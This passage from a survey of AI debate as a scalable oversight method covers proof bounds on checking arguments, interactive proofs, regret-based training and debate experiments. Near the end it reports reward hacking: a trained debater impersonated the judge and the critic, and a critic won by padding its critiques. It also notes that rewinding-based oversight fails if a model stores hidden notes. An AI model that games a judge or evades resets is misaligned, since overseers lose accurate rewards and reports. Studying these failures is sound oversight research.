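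Bob's program may have to be large. The proof bounds its size by a multiple of q2³𐞥nd²/η², where q is the number of sub-claims and n is the length of the question. The factor 2³𐞥 is about a billion for ten sub-claims and has 90 digits for 99, so this guarantee is only useful when q is small. The margin η must also be smaller than the payoff 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, or Alice could gain as much by lying as by telling the truth.

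The proof that such a Bob exists also doesn't give a practical way to find him. It starts with a program that assigns every combination the same probability, then adjusts the probabilities whenever a test based on Alice's strategy can distinguish them from the true answers. It makes few enough adjustments to keep the program small, but each one requires the true answers, which could take exponential time to compute.

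The first version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which led to an error in its main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error and are co-authors of the July 2026 revision.

### Sampling the evidence

Li and colleagues designed a simpler protocol for the same class of problems.

1. Alice answers the question, splits it into q sub-claims and gives an answer to each. These answers must support her conclusion under an agreed rule, such as a majority vote.
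2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, and Alice has to defend her answer to it in the same way.
4. After d levels, the judge asks a person about the last sub-claim. Alice wins if the person agrees with her answer.

Suppose Alice's claim is true if a majority of 99 published papers are correct and support it, and she says that 66 of them, or two-thirds, meet both conditions. If her claim is false, at most 49 do, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, his chance of picking one she is wrong about is at least 17 in 66, or just over one in four, even if he knows nothing about the papers.

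For other rules, Bob gives each sub-claim a nonnegative weight, chosen so that the weights add up to at least 1 in every set of answers whose reversal would change the conclusion. The smallest possible total weight, ρ, is called the *fractional block sensitivity*. In the example, Bob can give each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17, for a total of 66/17, or about 4. He then picks each sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all her wrong answers would change it, so those answers have a total weight of at least 1, and Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. Finding the weights is easy for a majority vote, but for an arbitrary rule the number of sets can grow as fast as 2𐞥.

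Now suppose Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support her claim. If she is wrong about even one of them, she has no majority, but Bob might have only one chance in 50 of finding that paper. The sensitivity is 50, so if the limit is 4, Alice loses at once, even if all 50 papers do support her claim.

Each further level multiplies the chance of catching a lie by 1/ρ. The table shows three debates, each with 99 sub-claims at every split and a depth of 3.

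| What Alice's case needs at every level | Sensitivity | Lowest chance that one debate catches a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| A majority, with 66 of 99 in support | About 4 | 1 in 4³ = 64 |
| A majority, with 50 of 99 in support | 50 | 1 in 50³ = 125,000 |
| All 99 sub-claims | 99 | 1 in 99³ = 970,299 |

Checking every final sub-claim would also take 99³ = 970,299 checks. With a sensitivity of 4, we can repeat the debate instead. An honest Alice never loses if she can answer every sub-claim and the human answers are right, so a single loss exposes a false claim. If her claim is false, 191 debates, each needing one human answer, give at least a 95 per cent chance of catching her.

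*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* measures stability differently, but a decomposition is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity is at most ρ, so both protocols reject the same arguments. Li and colleagues consider this natural, since we should be suspicious of any conclusion that depends on many uncertain human judgements all being right. But some true conclusions can only be supported that way. The ship in the earlier example was safe only if all ten of its critical parts were sound, which gives a sensitivity of 10. With a limit of 4, Alice could not use that argument to defend a safe ship. Many of the honest physics arguments had the same weakness.

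### One reply for every opponent, or one for each

The three protocols also differ in what they guarantee when Alice's answer is false. We can write A for a strategy of Alice's and B for a strategy of Bob's, with each debater restricted to feasible programs where the protocol requires it. There are two possible guarantees:

- *Dominant-strategy*: ∃B ∀A, B beats A. Bob has one strategy that works against every Alice.
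- *Stackelberg*, with Alice leading: ∀A ∃B, B beats A. For every strategy that Alice commits to, Bob has a reply that beats it, but he may need a different one each time.

A winning strategy, as defined for Zermelo's and Martin's theorems, satisfies the dominant-strategy condition. The two conditions are equivalent in any determined game when computation is unlimited, but they can differ when it is limited, as they did in the debate about halting.

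Prover-estimator debate gives the Stackelberg guarantee because the proof builds Bob's program out of Alice's, and Bob's program is larger than hers. An Alice with an even larger program may beat that Bob. The theorem then gives a still larger Bob who beats her, but it never gives a single Bob who beats all of these Alices. For the honest Alice, however, the same truthful strategy works against every Bob.

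| Protocol | Arguments it can handle | Main cost | Guarantee when Alice is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient | Those of polynomial length that people could check in full | Alice writes out everything | One Bob beats every Alice, on every question |
| Prover-estimator | Stable ones whose sub-claims Alice can answer | Bob's program grows with 2³𐞥 | Each Alice has a Bob who does well against her, on average over questions |
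| Li and colleagues' protocol | The same as prover-estimator | About ρᵈ debates per question | One Bob beats every Alice with high probability, on every question |

The prover-estimator guarantee applies only on average across questions. If Alice and Bob reach an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, where ε measures how closely the assumptions hold. With ε at 1 per cent, she could still be wrong on almost 5 per cent of the questions, possibly the most important ones. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, by contrast, Bob has the same chance of catching a false answer on every question.

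That chance may be small in a single debate, so Bob doesn't have a strategy that always wins. But for any threshold below 1, enough repetitions give him a strategy that wins with probability above that threshold. This is a winning strategy in the threshold games used earlier for judges with uncertain verdicts.

### The limit for black-box judgement

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better as long as human judgement remains a black box. Their theorem covers a tree of sub-claims with d levels, where every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and each final sub-claim depends on a different human answer. The judge and an honest Bob work together as one checker, which sees the whole tree, can question Alice without limit, and can look up m human answers. Under these conditions, another possible set of human answers reverses the truth of Alice's claim but changes the checker's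 probability of accepting it by at most m/ρᵈ.

A checker that is right at least 95 per cent of the time in both cases therefore needs at least 0.9ρᵈ answers. With a sensitivity of ρ = 4 and a depth of d = 3, that is 58 answers. If all 99 sub-claims are necessary at every level, the minimum at the same depth is about 873,000.

The reason is easiest to see in this last case. If the checker looks up 1,000 of the 970,299 answers, some answer has at most about a 0.1 per cent chance of being looked up. If only that answer were wrong, Alice's claim would be false, but the checker would almost never notice.

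The bound counts Bob's predictions of human judgement as well as the judge's questions to people, so doubly-efficient debate is not a counterexample. In that protocol the judge may ask only one question, but Bob first has to check every answer himself.

In this model, the theorem confirms Barnes and Christiano's 2020 suspicion that we can only trust a large argument if random checking would find its flaws. Having more people vote on each step doesn't remove this limit. Suppose Alice's argument has 99 necessary steps and three people vote on each. Two wrong votes on the same step, out of 297 in total, are enough to overturn her conclusion. The extra votes protect against occasional human mistakes, but they don't make a single false step easier to find.

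Random checking may not require a second debater if an argument is robust. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, consider computations whose output stays the same if a share ε of the human answers change. One AI system reports all the answers and proves that the output follows from them, and the judge checks a random sample of the answers. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, reduce the work this takes by repeatedly restoring the AI system to an earlier state and asking it different questions. The system cannot adjust its answers to fit one another, because it doesn't remember the other questions. The guarantee fails if the system can store notes somewhere that the judge does not reset. In a test using the MNIST digits, the judge needed a median of about 76 answers, compared with up to 67 million for running the largest computation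 directly.

These methods remove the need for an honest opponent, but the limit on sensitive arguments still applies. If an argument tolerates a share ε of wrong answers, its sensitivity is at most about 1/ε, so Li and colleagues' bound allows checks that use this little computation.

One way to get past the bound is to avoid relying on human judgement for the sensitive parts. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests requiring Lean proofs for mathematical sub-claims and using debate for the rest. Software can then check every step of a proof with little computation, so it is no longer a problem that a single error would invalidate the proof.

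Another way is to find some structure in the human answers. Chen and colleagues show that the judge needs only one answer if the oracle is a *low-degree polynomial*, a function so constrained that two different ones disagree at almost every point, so an error anywhere shows up almost everywhere. A database can be converted into such a function, but nobody has shown that human judgement behaves like one. Li and colleagues think it is implausible that we could "read the code" of human judgement, as the strongest classical proof systems would require, though some weaker assumption about its structure might be enough.

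They also suggest that a protocol might be able to exploit Alice's ignorance if it only had to work against an Alice with limited computing power. In the debate about RSA-2048, she doesn't know where the factor is either, but their lower bound allows her any strategy at all. They leave open whether such a protocol exists.

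## Whether a weak judge can check that a strategy wins

Suppose Alice has a winning strategy and wants to convince the judge that it wins. She could point to a debate she has won, hand over the strategy with or without a certificate that it wins, or answer the judge's questions about it. How much each of these proves depends on the verdict rule and on what the judge can compute.

### One transcript

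In the three-statement debate used earlier, Alice wins on the transcript 000, but Bob could have forced a win by replying 1 to her opening 0. The transcript doesn't show that his reply of 0 was a mistake.

Irving and colleagues describe a debate as one path through the tree of all possible arguments. The whole tree justifies the right answer, but a single path is evidence about the tree if strong debaters chose it. They compare the judge to an amateur who watches two professionals play one game of Go. The amateur can't evaluate the moves but can infer that the winner is probably the better player.

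Alice's win proves that she has a winning strategy as long as Bob played well, even if her own statements were poor. If Bob always wins when he has a winning strategy, his loss means he has none, so by Zermelo's theorem Alice has one. But nobody knows in advance who will lose, so the judge can rely on the result only if both debaters are strong.

Suppose each debater is equally likely to have the winning strategy, and whoever has it wins 90 per cent of the time. After one debate, the winner has a 90 per cent chance of being the debater with the winning strategy. If the debater with the strategy wins only 55 per cent of the time, that chance falls to 55 per cent. Watching more debates helps only if the mistakes vary, because the judge learns nothing more from repeated debates in which Bob overlooks the same reply.

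The judge could also test Alice's strategy against random replies, but this would expose a flawed strategy only if it loses fairly often. If Bob's replies total 100 bits and only one of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences beats Alice, a million random tests have less than a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of finding it.

### Reading the strategy

Now suppose Alice hands over her strategy S as a circuit that computes each of her statements from the transcript so far. The debate has polynomial length, and the judge is a polynomial-time algorithm H. As before, T(S, y) is the transcript that results when Bob's statements are y. The strategy wins exactly when

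∀y H(q, T(S, y)) = 1.

S already contains all of Alice's choices, so only one quantifier is left and checking whether S wins is in coNP. If S doesn't win, some list of replies beats it, and the judge can confirm this by replaying the debate with those replies.

Checking is also *coNP-complete*, meaning that we can translate every problem in coNP into it in polynomial time. The standard coNP-complete problem is to decide whether a logical formula is a tautology, meaning true for every setting of its variables. We can turn any formula into a debate in which Alice says nothing and Bob makes a single statement that sets each variable to true or false. Alice wins if this setting makes the formula true. Her only strategy is to stay silent, and it wins exactly when the formula is a tautology. A polynomial-time method for checking strategies would therefore recognise tautologies in polynomial time,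 and P would equal NP.

Having the strategy still helps, since deciding who wins without it is PSPACE-complete.

Programs that work with quantified formulas check strategies by substitution. *Reintroducing the Second Player in EPR* (2026) explains that we can treat a strategy for the player who chooses at each "there is" as a list of functions, called Skolem functions. In the three-statement debate, Alice opens with x = 1 and closes with z = 1 − y. After we substitute these into the verdict rule, Bob's reply y is the only variable left. The judge checks the two possible transcripts, 101 and 110, and Alice wins both.

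The judge also has to check that each function uses only what Alice has heard by the time she moves. In Matching Pennies, "say whatever Bob says" would win every time, but Alice can't follow it because she doesn't hear Bob first.

Checking a strategy is often manageable in practice, even though it is coNP-complete. Seidl (2024), in *Models and Counter-Models of Quantified Boolean Formulas*, describes a workflow in which one program solves the formula and a separate program checks its certificate. A third program extracts a strategy from the certificate, and a fourth checks the strategy. Karthikeyan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Practical Zero-Knowledge Proof for PSPACE*, let a player prove that she knows a winning strategy while revealing only its size. On a standard collection of test formulas, their software verified 82 per cent of the available strategies within 100 seconds,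 which excludes formulas for which they couldn't obtain a strategy.

Alice could attach a proof that her strategy wins. But if every winning strategy had a proof of polynomial length that the judge could check in polynomial time, every tautology would have one too. NP would then equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. Karthikeyan and colleagues note that the proofs they use can be exponentially long, although many formulas from real problems have proofs of reasonable size.

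The strategy may also be too large to hand over, even if Bob speaks once and Alice replies once. Suppose Bob names a formula and Alice has to find values that make it true. A circuit that gave her a winning reply whenever one existed would tell us which formulas can be made true. *Presburger Functional Synthesis* (2025) shows that polynomial-size circuits for such replies always exist if and only if every problem in NP has polynomial-size circuits, with a separate circuit for each input length. The paper describes this as unlikely.

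### Certificates for endless debates

In an endless debate, Alice's strategy wins if it produces a transcript in W against every infinite sequence of replies. There are uncountably many such sequences, and the judge can't finish reading even one.

Under some rules, a finite search can still help. Suppose the rules cap the length of statements, and programs can compute both Alice's strategy and the judge's readings. If Alice wins by convincing the judge at some point, a program can confirm that her strategy wins by searching for a number N such that she convinces the judge within N statements, whatever the replies. König's lemma guarantees that N exists if the strategy wins. If she wins by never making a certain kind of mistake, a program can find a flaw in her strategy by trying longer and longer lists of replies. The first search may run forever if her strategy doesn't win, and the second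 may run forever if it does.

Neither search works if Alice wins when the judge eventually favours her for good, even if every statement is a single bit. Take a computable tree whose steps are whole numbers. Bob spells out a path through it, writing each number n as n zeros followed by a one. The judge favours Alice except when Bob completes another legal step. Alice's statements don't matter, so her strategies all win if the tree has no endless path and all lose if it has one. Checking whether a single strategy wins therefore determines whether the tree has an endless path, which no hyperarithmetical oracle can do for every tree.

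Aguilera and Lubarsky distinguish between having a winning strategy and knowing that one has it. In their example, Alice wins a game by reaching a position with no legal continuation. If every possible play ends in such a position, then all of her strategies win. The only way Aguilera and Lubarsky see to know that every play ends is to give each position an ordinal rank that decreases with every move, since ordinals can't decrease forever.

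For example, suppose Bob announces how many rounds of questions he will ask and, at the start of each round, how many questions it will contain. If five questions remain in the current round and two more rounds follow, the rank is ω·2 + 5, where ω·2 is two copies of ω, one after the other. Each question lowers the 5 by one. When a new round starts, the finite number of questions Bob announces replaces one copy of ω. The judge can check the ranks one statement at a time, without considering infinite transcripts.

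The judge also has to be sure that the ranks can't fall forever. This is clear for ω·2 + 5, but if Alice uses an unfamiliar ordering described by a program, establishing this can be as hard as establishing the original claim.

Aguilera and Lubarsky's *witnessed winning strategy* generalises this idea to every Borel rule that a program can describe. It consists of a strategy, a witness and a test that examines only the strategy and the witness. A strategy must pass the test with some witness exactly when it wins. Any collection of sets that contains a winning strategy and satisfies a certain weak set theory must also contain a witness for that strategy.

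Every winning strategy in such a game has a witness, and proofs of determinacy usually produce both together. But the witness can be more complex than the strategy. In one of their Σ₂ games, Bob has to describe Gödel's constructible hierarchy up to the stage σ mentioned earlier, while Alice tries to show that his description is wrong. Bob can win by telling the truth. We can define this strategy once we have built the hierarchy up to σ, but to define a witness that it wins, we have to continue to the later stage δ. These witnesses are infinite objects, so they don't help a human judge.

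### An interactive proof without Bob

In a debate of fixed length, the labels from backward induction would serve as a certificate, but there can be exponentially many. Alice can instead convince the judge by answering questions.

In an *interactive proof*, a prover with unlimited computing power exchanges messages with a polynomial-time judge who can make random choices. The prover can convince the judge of a true claim, but the judge accepts a false one only with a small probability, whatever the prover says. In a 1992 paper, Adi Shamir proved that the problems with interactive proofs are exactly those in PSPACE, a result known as IP = PSPACE. So Alice can prove that she has a winning strategy in a debate of polynomial length without showing the strategy and without Bob taking part. By the same method, she could prove that Bob has one.

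The method turns the verdict rule into a polynomial, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "P and Q" becomes PQ, and "P or Q" becomes 1 − (1 − P)(1 − Q). "For all y" multiplies the values at y = 0 and y = 1, and "there is a y" combines them using the formula for "or". Unlike the original rule, the polynomial can be evaluated at numbers other than 0 and 1.

For the three-statement debate, we can use

f(x, y, z) = (1 − x)(1 − y)(1 − z) + x(1 − y)z + xy(1 − z),

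which is 1 on the three transcripts where Alice wins and 0 on the other five. Alice claims that "there is an x such that for all y there is a z" has the value 1. In each round she sends a polynomial that gives the value of the rest of the formula for every value of the next variable. The judge checks that it fits her previous claim and then picks a random value for that variable. All calculations use remainders after division by the prime number 101.

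| Alice sends | The judge checks | Random value | Alice's next claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| g(x) = x − x² + x³ | g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1, and "or" gives 1 | x = 5 | g(5) = 105, which leaves 4 |
| h(y) = 21 − 61y + 45y² | h(0) × h(1) = 21 × 5 = 105, which leaves 4 | y = 2 | h(2) = 79 |
| k(z) = 14 − 19z | k(0) = 14 and k(1) = −5, and "or" gives 79 | z = 3 | k(3) = −43 |

Finally, the judge calculates f(5, 2, 3), gets −43 as well, and accepts.

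If Alice's claim is false, she has to send a false polynomial, because the true one would fail the check. Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree on at most d values, so at a random value her polynomial is probably wrong too. She then has another false claim to defend, and this repeats until the judge can test the claim directly. The judge's random choice replaces Bob's job in the prime-counting debate, which was to find the half that contained the error.

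In this example the judge can limit the three degrees to 4, 2 and 1. A false claim then survives with probability at most 7/101, about 7 per cent. With a prime near a billion, the probability is below 1 in 100 million.

Each additional quantifier can double the degree, so Shamir's proof adds steps to keep the degrees small. Karthikeyan and colleagues still think the method takes too much computation for formulas from real problems.

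### When a person gives the verdict

The judge could calculate f(5, 2, 3) in the last step because f is a formula. If a person gave the verdicts instead, the judge would have to ask her who wins a debate in which Alice says 5, Bob says 2 and Alice says 3, although the only legal statements are 0 and 1. Even if she answered, we would have no reason to expect her answers to fit a polynomial.

In complexity theory, a result *relativises* if it remains true when everyone can consult the same oracle. IP = PSPACE doesn't relativise. In 1994, Richard Chang and others proved that it fails with a random oracle, which answers each question at random but gives the same answer if asked again. The PSPACE theorem for debate does relativise, because the judge needs a verdict only on the transcript the debaters produced.

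A debate with one statement shows what the second debater contributes. Bob says 100 bits, and a person decides whether they refute Alice's claim. Suppose that nothing he could say refutes it, and that Alice, without Bob, convinces a judge who asks the person about a million statements. Some statement y has less than a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of being among them. Now suppose instead that the person would decide that y refutes the claim, but all the person's other verdicts stay the same. The claim is now false, but if Alice sends the same messages as before, the judge will almost certainly accept it. If Bob takes part, he can say y, and the judge has to ask only one question. But Bob has to find y first, and he may not have enough computing power to do so.

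The problem remains even if the judge is protected only against provers with limited resources. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, consider a cheating prover who can ask a random oracle only a limited number of questions. They prove that for some computations of t steps, the judge still needs to ask a number of questions roughly proportional to t, which it could do by running the computation itself. Without the oracle, the judge's work can grow as slowly as a power of the logarithm of t.

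Chen and colleagues cite a rule of thumb from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team: results about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. The reasoning is that we can ask people questions but can't rewrite people as formulas. This reasoning doesn't apply to tasks that software can judge.

### Interactive proofs for oracle circuits

Chen and colleagues nevertheless want to avoid the second debater, because debate requires two AI systems of equal ability, at least one of them truthful. They study circuits in which some gates consult an oracle, such as human judgement. One prover is enough if the output is *ε-robust*, meaning that it stays the same when at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change.

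Their definition accounts for the effects of one answer on later questions. Suppose a literature review first asks whether each study is relevant and then asks about the quality of the relevant ones. A wrong answer about relevance changes which quality questions are asked. The definition counts only the original error, but it requires the output to stay the same despite all the changes that error causes.

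In their most efficient protocol for robust circuits, Alice sends only a short cryptographic fingerprint of her list of questions and answers before she proves that the output follows from it. The judge then picks 2/ε entries at random for her to reveal and checks them against the oracle. She can't change the list at this stage, because a changed list wouldn't match the fingerprint. If ε is 1 per cent, the judge checks 200 answers, and a list with more than 1 per cent of its answers wrong has at most about a 13 per cent chance of passing.

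This protocol is secure only against provers limited to polynomial time, since a more powerful prover might find two lists with the same fingerprint. Another version is secure against any prover, but the number of answers the judge must check also grows with the number of levels of questions that depend on earlier answers.

If the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, the judge needs to ask it only one question, even if the circuit isn't robust. Alice commits to one polynomial that encodes all the questions and another that encodes all the answers. The judge picks a random point, asks the oracle the question encoded there, and compares the reply with Alice's answer at that point. But a random point usually doesn't encode a real question, so a human oracle couldn't answer it.

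Robustness is a poor assumption for deciding who can win a long debate, though it is reasonable for a review of many studies. Suppose Alice and Bob each make 50 one-bit statements, and Alice has a winning strategy. Any strategy for Bob is consistent with 2⁵⁰ transcripts, one for each sequence of statements Alice could make. If the verdicts on all of these went to Bob, his strategy would be a winning one. Changing 2⁵⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰ verdicts is therefore always enough to change the winner, so ε has to be less than 2⁻⁵⁰. The judge would then need to check more than 10¹⁵ verdicts.

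Chen and colleagues also assume that the judge has a description of the computation and lacks only the power to run it. They leave open how to verify tasks that nobody knows how to do, and which real tasks are robust.

### Reading a few bits of a debate

With two debaters, the judge can often leave most of the transcript unread. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the *debate query complexity* of a yes-or-no question about n bits of input as the smallest number ℓ such that, in some debate, the judge reads at most ℓ bits of the input and transcript combined and the side with the right answer can always force the correct verdict. The transcript can be any length.

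They prove that the problems for which this number grows only logarithmically with n are exactly those in *PSPACE/poly*. These are the problems an algorithm can solve using polynomial memory and a hint of polynomial length that depends only on the input's length.

The judge needs to read only a few bits for these problems because the debaters can treat the judge's procedure as a circuit and argue about it as they did about the million-gate circuit. After a debate of polynomial length, Alice states the value of every gate in the judge's circuit, and Bob challenges one of these values. If the circuit has m gates, the judge reads about log₂ m + 3 bits.

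For the converse, suppose the judge reads a·log₂ n bits for some constant a, choosing each one after seeing the last. Then there are fewer than nᵃ places the judge could ever look at. The debaters can skip the rounds the judge could never read, which leaves a debate of polynomial length. The hint is a table, also of polynomial length, that lists what the judge does next in each case.

The judge can't manage with much less if every input bit matters. For each bit, there are then two inputs that differ only in that bit and have different right answers. If Alice argues as she honestly would for one and Bob argues as he honestly would for the other, the same transcript can arise from either input, so the judge must read that bit to tell them apart. A judge who must be able to reach any of n input bits needs to read at least log₂ n bits, or about 20 for a million-bit input. Making random choices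 saves at most three bits if the judge must be right at least two-thirds of the time.

Proving a much higher minimum would be difficult. A proof that some problem in NP requires log₂ n + 6 bits would also show that every circuit for it needs at least 8n gates. The best known lower bound for an explicit problem is about 5n, according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues.

These results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and know the judge's procedure. Alice writes out that procedure gate by gate, which she couldn't do for a person or for a language model whose workings she doesn't know. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how much a judge has to read when debaters have limited computing power, when they can't see how the judge works, or when the verdict depends on people's answers to questions.

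## Whether training finds a winning strategy

Developers train a language model to debate by reinforcement learning, which makes statements more likely when they have earned a reward. In self-play, copies of one model take both sides, and the judge's verdict determines the reward. Training therefore raises each side's win rate against the opponents it currently meets, but a winning strategy has to beat every opponent.

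In the three-statement debate used earlier, Alice wins on 000, 101 and 110. Suppose Bob has learned to reply 0 every time. Alice can then win every debate by saying 0 twice, and her reward gives her no reason to change. If Bob ever tries replying 1 to her opening 0, he wins and earns a reward, and Alice has to look for the real winning strategy, which opens with 1. If he never tries it, training ends with Alice winning every debate, even though her strategy would lose to that reply.

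### Learning with low regret

Game theorists measure learning against changing opponents by *regret*. A player's regret after T rounds is the gap between what the player earned and what the best single option would have earned against the same opponents. If both players in a zero-sum game keep their average regret close to zero, their average play approaches an equilibrium.

Suppose one of Alice's options is a winning strategy. That strategy would have won all T debates. Her regret is the number of debates she lost, so low regret means she rarely loses. But she may never use the winning strategy, because other strategies also win against weak opponents.

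*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies regret in games where the number of options, N, is as large as the number of possible sentences. Standard algorithms need computing time per round that grows with N. The paper avoids this by assuming an *optimisation oracle*, a black box that takes the opponent's past moves and returns the option that would have done best against them.

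Even with this oracle, an efficient algorithm can have regret of about √N. A *smooth* oracle, which adds random noise to each option's score before choosing the best, keeps expected regret to a constant times √(T ln N) with one call per round. The noise helps by making the player hard to predict. In Matching Pennies, for example, Bob wins every time if he can predict Alice's word.

Chen and colleagues also give an algorithm that controls *internal regret*, which is what a player could have gained by replacing every use of one option with another. For 10,000 rounds and a 1 per cent allowed chance that the guarantee fails, it makes about 138,000 oracle calls per round. Internal regret matters mainly in games that are not zero-sum, so debate can use the method that needs fewer oracle calls.

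The bound depends on what counts as an option. If Alice makes a single argument of 100 bits, ln N is about 69, and her average regret falls below 1 per cent after roughly 700,000 debates, ignoring the constant. In a longer debate, each option is a whole strategy. If each side makes 50 one-bit statements, a strategy for Alice fixes about 2⁵⁰ replies, and the bound guarantees nothing until she has played about 800 trillion debates. If we instead count only programs of up to a million bits, she needs about 7 billion debates to reach 1 per cent, but there may be no winning program that short.

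The oracle is a larger assumption, because each call counts as a single unit of time. Suppose Alice wins if she names a prime factor of RSA-2048. The best option in hindsight is a factor, so a noiseless oracle would find one in a single call. The theorem gives a way to turn an ability to find best replies into good play, but it assumes that ability is already available.

*The Hidden Game Problem* (Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan, 2025) assumes that only r of the N options are good, and that each of these earns more than all the others whatever the opponent does. Its algorithm finds good options and limits a stricter form of regret over T rounds to about √(Tr³ ln r), which doesn't depend on N. With r = 100, this bound becomes informative after about 5 million rounds. The algorithm still requires a smooth oracle. The paper's example of a good option is a grammatical sentence, but a debater needs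 to find the sentences that win, which may be a small fraction of the grammatical ones.

Chen and colleagues tested noise in debates on 100 reading questions, with GPT-3.5 as both debaters and judge. They added noise to the judge's scores, made the debaters' wording more random, or did both. Doing both led the judge to the right answer significantly more often than a control without noise (p = 0.045), but this is weak evidence because they tested three variants. The models' weights never changed, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether training finds good strategies.

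### When debaters have to learn what convinces the judge

An optimisation oracle can already score every argument, but in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, the debaters don't know the judge's rule and have to infer it from verdicts. One example shows how a debater can win without being right.

The judge asks the same yes-or-no question in every round. Alice proposes an answer and supports it with one of two arguments. If she uses the sound argument, the judge rules for the true answer no matter what Bob says. If she uses the other argument, the judge accepts whichever answer Bob names. Alice doesn't know which argument is sound, so she picks an answer and an argument at random and changes them only after she loses.

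She has a 1 in 4 chance of starting with the false answer and the unsound argument. If she does, and Bob always agrees with her, she wins every round despite being wrong. If Bob always disagrees, she loses with every combination except the right one, which she finds after 1.5 losses on average.

A worst-case count of Bob's losses does not show that a Bob who always agrees is a bad opponent, because Alice might use the sound argument every time, and then any Bob would lose every round. The paper therefore counts only the losses Bob could have avoided. The number of wrong answers is at most this count plus Alice's losses, so if training makes both small, Alice is usually right.

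Training may not be able to make both small. In another example, opposing debaters who minimise their worst-case regret can be wrong half the time, while two who cooperate to learn the judge's rule make at most one mistake. Errors by the judge also do more damage than wrong labels do in ordinary online learning, where k wrong labels eventually add little more than k mistakes. For some classes of judge, a learner who could learn the rule with at most d mistakes from a reliable judge must make a number proportional to kd if k verdicts are wrong.

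### Experiments with prompted debaters

Most experiments on debate measure how often the judge is right. The results are evidence of how well judges can check arguments, but they don't show that either side played a winning strategy, since a better liar could undo any gain in accuracy.

The 2018 experiment with handwritten digits came closer to perfect play because the debaters searched the game tree. Irving and colleagues also ran a four-pixel version of the six-pixel test described earlier, in which debate raised the judge's accuracy from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent. This is evidence that search can find good moves in a very small game, but the experiment involved no trained debaters and no language.

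Later researchers tested debate on reading comprehension, using a collection of long passages called QuALITY. In early tests, published in 2022, short debates did not help human judges. In 2023, Michael and others found that when the debaters could read the passage and the judge could not, debate between people beat *consultancy*, in which one adviser argues for an assigned answer. Khan and others found a similar benefit with language models in 2024. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that the advantage shrank when the judge could read the passage too. Some of the benefit must have come from debaters quoting text the judge lacked. When Kenton and others tested tasks without hidden text in 2024, debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone.

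*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports a test on programming contest problems and visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the judge sees the whole problem and the proposed solution. Debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings of a strong debater with a weaker judge, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives right and wrong solutions equal weight. In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims rather than just summarising them. With only five pairings, it is still a hypothesis that these conditions explain debate's advantage. Further rounds after the critic's first statement made no measurable difference.

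The gains Carro and colleagues found among human judges also came from prompted debaters. When they asked judges about a related question instead of the one debated, accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but the increase was not statistically significant.

### Training debaters against a judge

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports one of the first experiments with trained debaters. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model on the reading questions, again with the passage hidden from the judge. Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, an AI judge in earlier work had believed a lone consultant about 90 per cent of the time, so the researchers trained a better-calibrated one. They measured the debaters' skill by win rate against other versions from the same training run, which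 doesn't show how the debaters would do against a different kind of opponent.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a team at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics. Alice writes a solution and Bob criticises it. A weaker model, which stays fixed during training, then decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of eight sampled verdicts that favour her, and Bob gets the rest. The team used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

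| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge, without Bob | 72.6% |
| The judge, after Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

Training with Bob kept Alice's accuracy near its peak for much longer, which matters more than the 2-point gain. Without him, her reward kept rising after the peak while her accuracy fell. She learned to impersonate the judge or Bob in her solutions, and by 30 per cent of the way through training she did so about 90 per cent of the time. So training on debate found better play, although Alice was still wrong on a quarter of the problems.

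The win rate in self-play can stay flat while both sides improve. To check whether both were still learning, the team played Alice from each stage of training against versions of Bob from slightly earlier and later. Alice kept improving against a fixed Bob until about 40 per cent of the way through training, and Bob kept improving against a fixed Alice until about 25 per cent. After that, neither improved consistently, and they did not seem to cycle between strategies. This is evidence that training had stabilised, but the team only tested Alice against versions of the opponent she trained with.

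Training also found a very successful strategy that had little to do with truth. In early runs without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, including many in which Alice must have been right. If a judge gives in to length, the truthful side may have no winning strategy at all. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped Bob from dominating, but they may also leave too little room to explain a subtle error.

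In a separate test, the team kept Alice's solutions fixed and rewarded Bob for leading the judge to the true verdict. He improved only slowly, but when they trained him just to label solutions as right or wrong, he learned to do it accurately. So Bob could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones but struggled to find words that convinced this judge. We can't tell whether training missed words that would have worked or whether the judge would have rejected anything he said.

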